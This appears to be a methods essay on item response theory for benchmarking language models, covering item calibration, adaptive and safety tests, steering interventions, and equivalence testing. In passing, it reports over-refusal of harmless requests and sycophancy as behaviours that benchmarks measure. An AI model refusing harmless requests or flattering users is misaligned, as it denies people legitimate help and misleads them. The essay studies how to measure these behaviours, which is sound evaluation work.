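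Discrimination also determines how much each answer counts toward the estimate. The two-parameter model weights each positive response by the item's discrimination, and two language models that answer the same items get the same position if their weighted totals match. Difficulty affects the comparison only when the models answer different items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but received positions of 1.2 and 0.6. The paper attributes the gap to the first model's success on harder questions, but those questions were also more discriminating.

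### From model responses to calibrated items

Calibration means estimating the difficulty and discrimination of every item. It starts with a table of responses that has one row per model and one column per item. Public leaderboards often provide this table for free. Li and colleagues used results for more than 3,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models. Before calibrating, they dropped items that more than 95% of models got right and items whose scores barely correlated with the models' total scores.

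Fitting then means choosing the positions, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed responses most probable. This can fail badly with few models, because an item may happen to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly. The fit then keeps improving as that item's discrimination rises without limit. A standard remedy is a prior, a statistical penalty that pulls extreme values toward typical ones.

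Picking the items with the highest estimated discrimination exaggerates how discriminating they are, just as picking significant results exaggerates effect sizes. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this exaggeration in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated those items in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination without priors and 68% with them.

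The next step is to check whether the fitted model describes the data. Li and colleagues used a standard index of misfit, for which values below 0.08 are acceptable. Their calibration scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on five benchmarks. They also computed the index for two earlier projects, and Metabench (2025) scored between 0.04 and 0.14. TinyBenchmarks (2024), which estimated up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models, had values in the hundreds, so far outside the usual range that the calculation itself probably failed.

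### Removing faulty items

When an item's answer key is wrong, stronger models often "fail" it at a higher rate than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this pattern into a score. They fitted each item's curve twice, once assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would. The key is suspect if the second curve fits better.

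They applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using responses from 114 models. Setting aside items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect items were mislabeled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But GPT-5.4 made these verdicts, based on the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, a correct answer key would look wrong in both the responses and the verdicts, so the true precision may be lower.

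A much simpler check, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% for the top 200. A researcher can run this check on a behavioral test without fitting a statistical model, and might find, for example, a sycophancy item where the "sycophantic" answer is correct because the user is right.

### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and stopping rules

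Once items are calibrated, a researcher can build one fixed, short test to use on every model. The simplest method ranks items by their total information across the calibration models, but it can choose many items that measure the same part of the scale. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) also tried adding items one at a time, choosing at each step the item that most reduced the models' combined standard errors. On a set of adversarial dialogues, the model ranking from a 51-item test built this way correlated at 0.87 with the full benchmark's ranking, compared with 0.68 for the simplest method.

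An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. It starts with an estimate of 0 for the model's position, gives the most informative item at that position, updates the estimate and repeats. A model that does well soon gets harder items. Li and colleagues' system, ATLAS, picks at random from the five most informative items so that it does not use the same few items every time.

An adaptive test can stop after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. ATLAS stops at a standard error of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and uses between 30 and 500 items. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) based the threshold on the purpose of the test, stopping once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, reaching that threshold took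 about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Ability estimates precise enough to rank models can be far too imprecise to test an intervention. If the estimates with and without steering each have a standard error of 0.3, and the errors are independent, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 0.3 × √2, or about 1.2 standard deviations of ability across the population of models. Even with a standard error of 0.1, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.4 standard deviations. An adaptive test may also give the two versions different items, which rules out an item-by-item paired comparison. A fixed test is usually better for before-and-after comparisons.

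The calculated standard error can also be too small. On HellaSwag, ATLAS stopped when the standard error reached 0.1, which implies an average error of about 0.08 in a model's position. The actual average difference from the full-benchmark position was 0.157. Overestimated discriminations could explain the gap, since the test selects the items with the highest estimates.

### How many items selection saves

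The fairest comparison for a set of selected items is a random subset of the same size. Hofmann and colleagues made this comparison for Fluid Benchmarking, their adaptive method. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models and then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during training.

The two main measures were rank error and fluctuation. Rank error is the difference between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much scores jump between successive points in training, and a steady climb scores about 1. The table lists random items twice, scored first by ordinary accuracy and then by IRT position.

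| Items | Rank error: random | Random + IRT | Adaptive | Fluctuation: random | Random + IRT | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptive items gave a slightly lower rank error than 500 random ones, and scores from ten adaptive items fluctuated about as much as scores from 500 random ones. Much of the gain in rank error came from IRT scoring, which doesn't require selecting items, while most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing items adaptively. These results are probably close to a best case, because the models ranged from almost untrained to fully trained, and no fixed set of items suits that whole range.

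Hofmann and colleagues also tested the two earlier short benchmarks. TinyBenchmarks groups similar items and keeps about 100 representative items per benchmark. Its rank error was much lower than that of 100 random items (9.8 versus 16.9), but its fluctuation was higher (30.5 versus 19.8). Metabench, with an average of 143 items, almost matched an adaptive test of the same length on rank error (8.7 compared with 8.6) but fluctuated about three times as much (17.9 compared with 5.5). Fluctuation is probably the more relevant measure for comparing two versions of one model.

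Li and colleagues compared ATLAS with the two short benchmarks and with 100 random items. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when predicting a model's accuracy on the full benchmark. The number of items is in parentheses.

| Test | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 4.9 (100) | 2.1 (100) | 2.4 (100) |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.0 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.9 (97) |
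| metabench, main version | 5.4 (133) | 1.7 (154) | 5.0 (93) |
| ATLAS, stopping at 0.1 | 4.8 (70) | 2.3 (48) | 2.0 (41) |

ATLAS used 41 of about 5,600 HellaSwag items, and its headline saving of up to 90% is relative to the full benchmark. Its error was about the same as that of 100 random items, with 30% to 59% fewer items. The study did not include random subsets as short as the ATLAS tests. If a random subset's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, subsets that short would have errors of about 5.9, 3.0 and 3.7 points, and choosing items adaptively would have reduced the error by roughly 20% to 45%.

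### Safety benchmarks, where random items often catch up

Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and checked how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the ten. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. For randomly chosen items, it uses the better of two scoring methods.

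| Benchmark | Full length | Short test | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so an adaptive test soon runs out of them, while a larger random sample includes some by chance. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection, perhaps because only 29 models had been tested on it, which left 19 for calibrating thousands of items. But WMDP had equally few models, and adaptive selection still helped a little.

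Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to 192 models and eight benchmarks. On HarmBench and two other refusal benchmarks, score estimates from ten adaptively selected items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random items. With 25 items the advantage was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They found a benefit on HarmBench, but the other study did not. They tested more models and used priors, but they also measured errors in scores rather than ranks, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

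Another advantage of a random subset is that its average score is an unbiased estimate of the full benchmark score, while a selected subset needs a fitted model to estimate that score. Selection is most useful when a researcher will give the same test to many models and each response is expensive to generate or grade. Spagliardi and colleagues advise against it for one-off evaluations, where calibration may cost more than it saves. Most single-intervention studies are one-off evaluations.

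### Calibrating with answer probabilities

Calibration becomes more precise if it uses the probability a language model gives to each answer as well as whether its answer was right. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) built a statistical model that accepts both kinds of data. They assume that the two have the same expected value, the $p$ of the two-parameter curve. A language model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 then contributes 0.7 instead of 0 or 1.

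In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with answer probabilities to 100 models with yes/no scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with yes/no scores. But adding models with yes/no scores to a sample with answer probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight. The size of these effects depends on the noise level they chose for the simulated probabilities.

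They then combined two public sets of MMLU results covering 6,544 models. For the 22 models in both sets, yes/no scores generally gave higher positions than probabilities did, mostly because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 by probability but 1 by yes/no scoring. Mixing the two kinds of data can therefore make models look different when only the scoring differs. A study that compares a model with and without an intervention should use the same kind of score for both.

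For models that reason before answering, the length of the reasoning may help instead. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning length to an IRT model and tests more than 80 open models on four mathematics benchmarks. More able models tended to write longer reasoning, and including its length improved predictions of performance on new questions.

### What calibration depends on

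The accuracy of item estimates is limited by the set of models used to fit them. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of models. With 100 independent models, the discrimination estimate for a medium-difficulty item has a standard error of about 0.26 when the true value is 1, even if the models' positions are known exactly. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the item's true information could vary ninefold within that interval.

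Many models share training data or descend from the same base model, so their responses are not independent. If 80 models fall into ten families of eight, and responses within a family have a leftover correlation of 0.2 after accounting for position, the design effect is 2.4. The 80 models then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. One precaution is to leave out near-duplicates, as Land and Bikel did by keeping only models whose right and wrong answers had correlations below 0.8 with one another.

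The calibration models also need to resemble the models being tested. Li and colleagues withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family from calibration and then tested them. The average error in predicted accuracy on a science benchmark rose from about 3.3 points to 4.4. It rose by the same amount when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones. Both increases are modest, but the later models were still from the same leaderboard.

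Models much stronger than the calibration models are harder to test adaptively. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the questions no calibration model answered correctly all look equally difficult. An adaptive test quickly gives a much stronger model those questions but cannot rank them by difficulty, so the items need recalibrating as models improve.

Saturated safety tests have the same problem. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues report that IRT still spreads these models over positions from 1.2 to 6.1, but the differences near the top are very uncertain. If all 1,000 items had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be 0.16 for a model with 95.7% safe responses but 1.0 for a model with 99.9%, because the second model's position depends on a single unsafe response.

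Giving each language model a single position also assumes that all the items measure the same thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using HarmBench and 81 language models. They compared different IRT models by their log-loss on responses left out of the fit, where lower is better. The best IRT model with one position per language model scored 0.322. An IRT model with separate positions for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

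The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorized it. Without them, the advantage of separate positions was much smaller, at 0.278 against 0.293. A single refusal score therefore summarizes HarmBench's other items reasonably well, but a test of refusal should exclude the copyright items or report them separately.

Items can also look unfair when a test mixes several abilities. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal position and found that 13 of 398 items still favored one developer, which IRT researchers call differential item functioning. When they matched models separately within each type of request, only one such item remained. The developers may still differ, since matching on the separate positions may have hidden real differences between them.

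### What "position" means for a behavior

Several groups have calibrated items for refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also covered truthfulness and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. In their main refusal tests, a higher position means that a model refuses more readily. An item's difficulty is the position at which a model refuses it half of the time. An openly harmful request has a low difficulty because nearly every model refuses it, while a cleverly disguised one has a high difficulty.

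Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across models, positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with positions on a test that rewards answering harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore call this dimension refusal strictness rather than safety. A higher position is not always better, because an intervention that raises it may be making the model more cautious about everything.

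The same statistical model would work for sycophancy. Position would be how sycophantic a language model generally is, and difficulty would be how strong that tendency must be before the language model gives the sycophantic answer half the time. Praising a user's mediocre poem would probably have a low difficulty, and agreeing that 7 × 8 is 54 a high one.

The two-parameter curve fits such behaviors only if the score records whether the behavior occurred. If the score records whether the model chose well, both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, but a reckless model might take the last one and an overcautious model the first. They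 replace the rising curve with a hill:

$$p = A \times \mathrm{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big) \times \mathrm{logistic}\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, and $A$ makes the peak equal to 1. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model was too cautious or too reckless, so the test needs items with different bands. For an intervention meant to reduce risk-taking, it is simpler to record how often the model picks the certain $10, because the two-parameter curve then applies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention sycophancy as a tendency of this kind but tested color preference, risk aversion, extraversion and the habit of answering without enough knowledge.

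*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) places items on a scale without calibrating them on responses. The release contains about 300 items for each of 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, agreeableness and need for power, but not sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote each item for a target band on a seven-level scale, and GPT-5.1 judged the item's band without seeing the target. The judged band matched the target exactly for 30.5% of items, and both of its ends were within one level of the target's for 83.2%.

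Such ratings do not depend on which models are available, but they show only that two language models interpret an item similarly. Response data are needed to determine whether the items separate real models. Giving 500 existing sycophancy prompts to 100 varied models would produce 50,000 responses, enough for a first calibration.

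## Which items detect a change caused by an intervention

The information in a set of calibrated items determines how small a shift a before-and-after test can detect. But calibration describes how models differ from one another, and an intervention may change a model in some other way.

### From item information to power

Suppose an intervention moves a model by $d$ on the IRT scale, where 1 is one standard deviation of position across the calibration models. If the items have total information $I$ at the model's position, each estimate of that position has a variance of $1/I$. With independent answers in the two conditions, the difference between the estimates has a variance of $2/I$. Setting $d$ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives the information needed for 80% power:

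$$I = \frac{2 \times 7.85}{d^2}$$

For $d = 0.3$ this is about 174. A well-placed item, whose difficulty matches the model's position, has information $a^2/4$, so the test needs about 700 such items with a discrimination of 1, or 175 with a discrimination of 2. The table shows how the number grows when the items are too easy or too hard for the model.

| Discrimination | Well placed | 1 unit away | 2 units away |
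|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,790 | 2,970 | 3,550 |
| 1 | 700 | 890 | 1,660 |
| 2 | 175 | 415 | 2,470 |

A highly discriminating item measures only a narrow part of the scale. Two units from their difficulty, items with a discrimination of 2 are less useful than items with a discrimination of 1.

The calculation assumes that the two-parameter curve fits and that the researcher knows every item's parameters exactly. Overestimated discriminations make a test look more powerful than it is. If the true values were 68% of the estimates, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found on AdvBench with priors, a test planned for 80% power would have about 48%.

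Assuming that answers before and after the intervention are independent usually overestimates the number of items needed. With a discrimination of 1, a shift of 0.3 raises the probability of a positive response by about 7.5 percentage points. If the answers were independent and the probability was near 50%, they would differ on half of the items, and the paired formula would give about 700 items, as the unpaired formula does. If only 25% of answers change, about 340 items are enough.

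Testing one model before and after an intervention resembles checking whether one patient has improved. Clinical researchers often do this with the reliable change index, which is the patient's change in score divided by the standard error of that change. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* explains that average effects in trials are a poor guide to which individuals changed. The standard error should depend on the patient's position on the scale. *Using Item Response Theory to Identify Responders to Treatment* found that some patients counted as changed when everyone had the same standard error, but not when IRT was used to calculate a standard error for each position. These patients' physical-function scores had moved by 9 to 10 points on average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. A model near the top of a refusal scale likewise needs a larger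 shift before a test can detect it.

### Why items that rank models well can miss an intervention

Suppose half the items in a sycophancy test concern facts and half ask for feedback on a user's writing, and models differ mostly on the factual half. Selecting items by information would keep mainly the factual ones. A steering vector built from feedback prompts might change only the feedback answers, and the selected test would miss that change.

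With the intervention, the log-odds of a positive response to item $i$ become

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_i) = a_i(\theta + d - b_i) + \zeta_i$$

Here $d$ is the shift in the model's position and $\zeta_i$ is an extra shift on item $i$ alone. The power calculation assumes that every $\zeta_i$ is zero. An item with a nonzero $\zeta_i$ shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that two models at the same position respond to it differently if only one has the intervention. An intervention can also change an item's discrimination.

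A difference in average scores is not evidence of DIF. On HarmBench, closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507 because the closed models were at higher positions on the latent scale. Stewart and colleagues found no item with DIF between the two groups.

### Effects that vary by symptom in antidepressant trials

Medicine has good data on how a treatment's effect varies between items. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 24 trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. The 5,313 patients were rated on 17 symptoms after six weeks of treatment. The average effect was −0.20 on the logit scale, where a negative value means milder symptoms, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across symptoms.

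Allowing for this variation nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, from 0.027 to 0.052. The formula for several behaviors gives almost the same answer:

$$\sqrt{0.027^2 + \frac{0.18^2}{17}} \approx 0.051$$

The standard error could not fall below about 0.044 even with unlimited patients, because the scale covers only 17 symptoms. For a new symptom of the same kind, Gilbert and colleagues predict an effect between −0.58 and +0.17, so the drugs might make it worse.

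The effect also correlated with a symptom's location on the scale, at about −0.5, so the most common symptoms improved most. Six core symptoms, including low mood and guilt, largely explained this correlation. Their average effect was about −0.38, compared with −0.11 for the other eleven, and the correlation almost disappeared once the analysis separated the two groups.

This is a reason for caution in item selection, because researchers using IRT choose items partly by location. The same drugs would have appeared more beneficial on a test of common symptoms than on a test of rare ones.

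Some items also respond to side effects. SSRIs can disturb sleep, appetite and sexual function, and the depression scale has items on all three. A patient's mood can therefore improve while some item scores get worse. Similarly, a vector that makes a model curt could lower its score on sycophancy items that measure warmth, even if the model still agrees with false claims.

### When more information does not mean more power

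Lee (2026), in *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, simulated trials in which 500 people, half of them treated, answered 20 yes/no items. Lee varied the test's information by changing the discrimination of all the items together. The treatment shifted people's ability by 0.24 standard deviations, equally on every item. Power rose from 46.6% at the lowest level of information to 72.3% at the highest.

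In another condition, the treatment helped on some items and hurt on others, with an average effect of zero across the population of items. An analysis that assumed the same effect on every item gave false positives 6.3% to 9.1% of the time. An analysis that let the effect vary across items gave them 4.1% to 6.1% of the time, close to the intended 5%. More information did not remove the first analysis's excess false positives, just as testing more items per behavior does not make up for testing few behaviors. The second analysis had less power to detect a real average effect. With equally variable effects and the highest level of information, its power was 58.6%, compared with 67.2% for the first.

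The link between information and power reversed when Lee held the treatment effect constant in logits instead of standard deviations of ability. Power then fell from 100% to 56% as information rose, and the simpler analysis produced up to 29% false positives. These figures are less precise because they come from 100 simulated trials per condition instead of 1,000. The reversal occurs because 0.4 logits equals 0.85 standard deviations of ability with the least discriminating items but only 0.21 with the most discriminating ones.

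Clinical trials and Lee's simulation have many people and few items, while a model evaluation usually has one or a few models and hundreds of items. Variation in the effect across items therefore adds less to the error in a model evaluation. The standard error from item-by-item differences already includes this variation, but the IRT standard error does not. If a third of items move the wrong way, detecting a shift of 0.3 with items that have a discrimination of 2 takes about 215 items instead of 175.

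The choice of effect scale matters even for a single model. If steering adds 0.3 to the log-odds of every item, whatever its discrimination, the test needs about 700 well-placed items, whether sharp or blunt. Sharp items reduce that number to 175 only if the intervention changes a model in the way models already differ from one another. A pilot can check this by comparing the change in log-odds on sharp and blunt items. If the changes are about equal, the researcher should choose items with baseline rates near 50% and ignore discrimination.

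### How to test for DIF with anchor items

A test for DIF needs a fixed point of comparison, because raising a model's position by 0.5 changes its responses in exactly the same way as lowering every item's difficulty by 0.5. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the responses alone, so they choose anchor items and assume that the intervention affects responses to these items only through the model's position.

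If all items have a discrimination of 1 and the log-odds on the anchors rise by 0.4, the estimated shift in position is 0.4. An item whose log-odds rise by 1.5 then has an extra shift of 1.1, and an item whose log-odds do not change has an extra shift of −0.4.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used this method on about 100 language models that answered the same questions in several languages. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They used the anchors to put each language on a common scale with English, then tested whether the difficulty of each remaining item had changed. A correction limited the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%.

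On average, 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM (translated math problems) and 31.8% of those in MMLU had shifted. The untested anchors were a quarter of all items, so if none of them shifted, about 36% and 24% of the full benchmarks did. A mild steering vector may shift fewer items, because it is a smaller change than translation.

Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages on the ranking of math items was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. On MMLU, short tests chosen in one language reproduced model rankings in another with a correlation of 0.88 when the IRT model used only difficulty, and 0.78 when it also used discrimination. An item that discriminates well in one condition may therefore not do so in another.

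Choosing the most stable items as anchors can select items that the intervention changed, because a large group of items that all shift by the same amount look stable relative to one another. It is safer to choose anchors in advance, with varied content and formats, and to repeat the analysis with a second set of anchors.

Educational researchers run similar checks before and after teaching. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* compared item parameters before and after physics lessons. The analysis used the pre-lesson answers from a random half of the students and the post-lesson answers from the other half, to keep the two sets of responses independent. A study that steers many models could split them the same way.

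With a single model, this test requires repeated answers to each item. For an item with a rate near 50%, detecting an extra shift of 1 logit takes about 63 answers from each version, or about 160 with a strict correction for testing 200 items. On multiple-choice items, token probabilities give the change in log-odds without sampling.

### When a change in answer format looks like a change in behavior

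Anchor items cannot reveal a change that affects all items, including the anchors. For example, if A is the sycophantic answer on every item, a vector that makes the model prefer the letter A will look like a sycophancy vector.

Gao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) by relabeling the answers after building the vector. The task was to judge whether an action was taboo, normal or expected in its setting. They built vectors for four models with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then tested the same vectors under all six assignments of letters to meanings. The table shows how far steering shifted the model's log-likelihoods toward the target meaning and toward the letter that originally stood for it.

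| Meaning of A / B / C | Toward the target meaning | Toward the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected / taboo / normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal / expected / taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

The shift toward the target meaning averages about 1.0 across the six rows. It would average zero if steering only changed the model's preference for letters, and did so equally under every assignment. Some of the effect therefore followed the meaning, but the average is less than a quarter of the shift measured with the original labels.

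On a test of logical relations between sentences, the vectors again followed the letters on average, although one of the four models showed the reverse. But on a test of everyday moral judgments, the vectors followed the meaning.

Total scores can hide a change in which items a model gets right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that took the same 250 yes/no questions. One was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "no". The other had the opposite pattern. An intervention that turned the first model into the second would change the score on every item but raise accuracy by only 2.4 points. If answering "yes" had been the target behavior on every item, the same intervention would seem to remove that behavior completely.

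The main protection is again to balance the answer labels in the test set. Psychological questionnaires include reverse-scored items for the same reason, as *The Ethics Engine* (2025) notes. A separate control can test for a general drift toward "yes". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added concept vectors to a Claude model and asked the model whether it noticed. The paper also added the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

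Correcting for answer preferences afterwards is less reliable. When Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by their choice of letter, the ranking correlated at 0.98 with one based on the answer text. Adding terms for letter preferences to their statistical model lowered the correlation to 0.88.

The rate of non-answers can also change separately from the behavior. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in English and Chinese and got no valid answer to 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. An intervention could change this rate too, so non-answers should count as a separate outcome.

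### Choosing items that respond to a pilot intervention

A more direct way to find sensitive items is to run a pilot intervention and keep the items whose scores change most. This can reduce the number of items needed, but reusing the pilot data to estimate the effect inflates the estimate. Even with new data, the result describes the effect on the selected items, not on the full set.

For example, suppose a vector raises sycophancy by an average of 5 points across a pool of 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of 10 points across items. A researcher samples ten answers per item from the model with the vector and ten from the model without it. The within-item variance is 1/6 for both versions. The researcher then keeps the 200 items with the largest measured increases.

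| Estimate | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Selected items, pilot answers | 34 |
| Selected items, fresh answers | 12 |
| All items | 5 |

The drop from 34 to 12 comes from noise. Many items were selected by luck, and fresh answers remove that error. The difference between 12 and 5 is real, because the selected items do respond more strongly, but 12 describes only those items. Gilbert and colleagues likewise warn that in trials, choosing items that are sensitive to a treatment makes the treatment look more effective without making it any better.

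With one fresh answer per item from each version, detecting the effect takes about 195 selected items or 1,080 random ones. But the pilot used 10,000 pairs of answers, so selecting items reduces the total number of answers needed only after about 12 later tests. Selection could suit a researcher who wants to screen many strengths or layers, but it is wasteful for a single comparison.

The selected items may also fail to detect the next intervention, because two vectors for the same behavior can change the answers to different questions. An answer can also change just because the model was already close to switching, and another model may be far from switching on the same item. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes abrupt switches on forced-choice items as steering strength increased.

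Selection can also bias comparisons between interventions, since items chosen for their response to vector A will tend to make A look better than vector B. The depression scale could have a similar bias because of side effects. Unlike SSRIs, the antidepressants amitriptyline and mirtazapine help people sleep and increase appetite, so a scale with many items on sleep and appetite would make them look better than SSRIs.

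### A two-stage procedure with a random control subset

A random control subset lets a researcher use sensitive items and still estimate the average effect on all items:

1. Define the population of items and balance the answer formats. Draw a random control subset, such as 300 items, and set it aside before any pilot.
2. Run the pilot on the remaining items, preferably with several vectors built from different training prompts. Keep the items that respond consistently, including when the answer labels change.
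3. Fix the selected set. Run the final intervention on both the selected items and the control subset, and collect fresh answers from both versions of the model.
4. Report the two effects separately. Use the selected items to test whether the intervention does anything, and the control subset to estimate its average effect.

In the example above, 200 selected items with one answer each give about 80% power. The 300 control items, with ten answers each, estimate the average effect to within about 2.4 points.

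The selected items may show a clear effect while the control subset shows almost none. If the interval around the control estimate is narrow, the intervention works on a limited group of items, and the researcher should name that group when reporting the effect. If the interval is wide, the researcher can report an effect on the selected items but cannot say how large the effect is across the population.

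## How to show that capabilities were preserved

Most papers on interventions claim that the target behavior changed and that the model's other abilities did not. The second claim is harder to support because an ordinary significance test is designed to detect a change and can easily miss one.

### Why "no significant drop" proves little

Suppose an intervention changes 10% of answers and truly lowers accuracy by 5 points. On a test with 100 questions, the researcher will find no significant drop about two times in three.

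*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks the results an AI agent gets from its tools. When a result looks wrong, such as a negative price, the program attaches a note that lists other tools to try. On tasks with deliberately corrupted results, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Several control experiments found no effect. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculated that the minimum detectable effects in these experiments were 17 to 19 points with 114 pairs of runs and 23 points with 50 pairs. They warn that readers cannot treat these null results as evidence of equivalence.

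One control tested for harm on 57 uncorrupted tasks, each run on two models. The agents completed 74 of 114 runs with the program and 74 without it. Five runs changed from failure to success with the program, and five changed the other way. The 95% interval for the change in completion rate is −5.3 to +5.3 points, much narrower than the stated limit of 17 points would suggest. That limit corresponds to a disagreement rate of about 45%, but the observed rate was 9%, which gives a limit of about 7.5 points. A 10-point loss is therefore implausible, but a 4-point loss is still possible.

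### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the intervention causes an unacceptable loss, and the data have to rule that out:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a non-inferiority margin $M$, the largest loss that the study will accept.
2. Run both versions of the model on the same items, and compute the average change and its standard error.
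3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the average change. This gives the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval.
4. If that lower bound is above $-M$, conclude that the loss is smaller than the margin. Otherwise, the test has not shown that the capability was preserved.

In the control experiment on uncorrupted tasks, the lower bound is about −4.6 points, which would meet a 5-point margin but not a 2-point one.

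The next table applies a 2-point margin to four possible results, all with 10% disagreement.

| Items | Change (points) | Lower bound | Significant drop? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.0 | −4.7 | No | Inconclusive |
| 3,000 | −0.6 | −1.5 | No | Loss is below 2 points |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.5 | Yes | Loss is real but below 2 points |
| 3,000 | −3.0 | −3.9 | Yes | Capability not preserved |

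Many papers would report both of the first two rows as "no significant drop", but only the second supports the claim that capabilities were preserved. The third shows that a loss can be statistically significant and still acceptable.

An equivalence test adds an upper limit, so the whole 90% interval must lie between $-M$ and $+M$. It suits outcomes where a shift in either direction would be a problem, such as a model's political leaning. A gain in accuracy is rarely a problem, so a non-inferiority test is enough for that outcome.

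If the intervention truly causes no loss, the variance of the paired differences is just the disagreement rate $d$, and 80% power requires

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\, d}{M^2} \approx \frac{6.18\, d}{M^2}$$

| Margin | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 15,500 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 340 | 690 | 1,700 |
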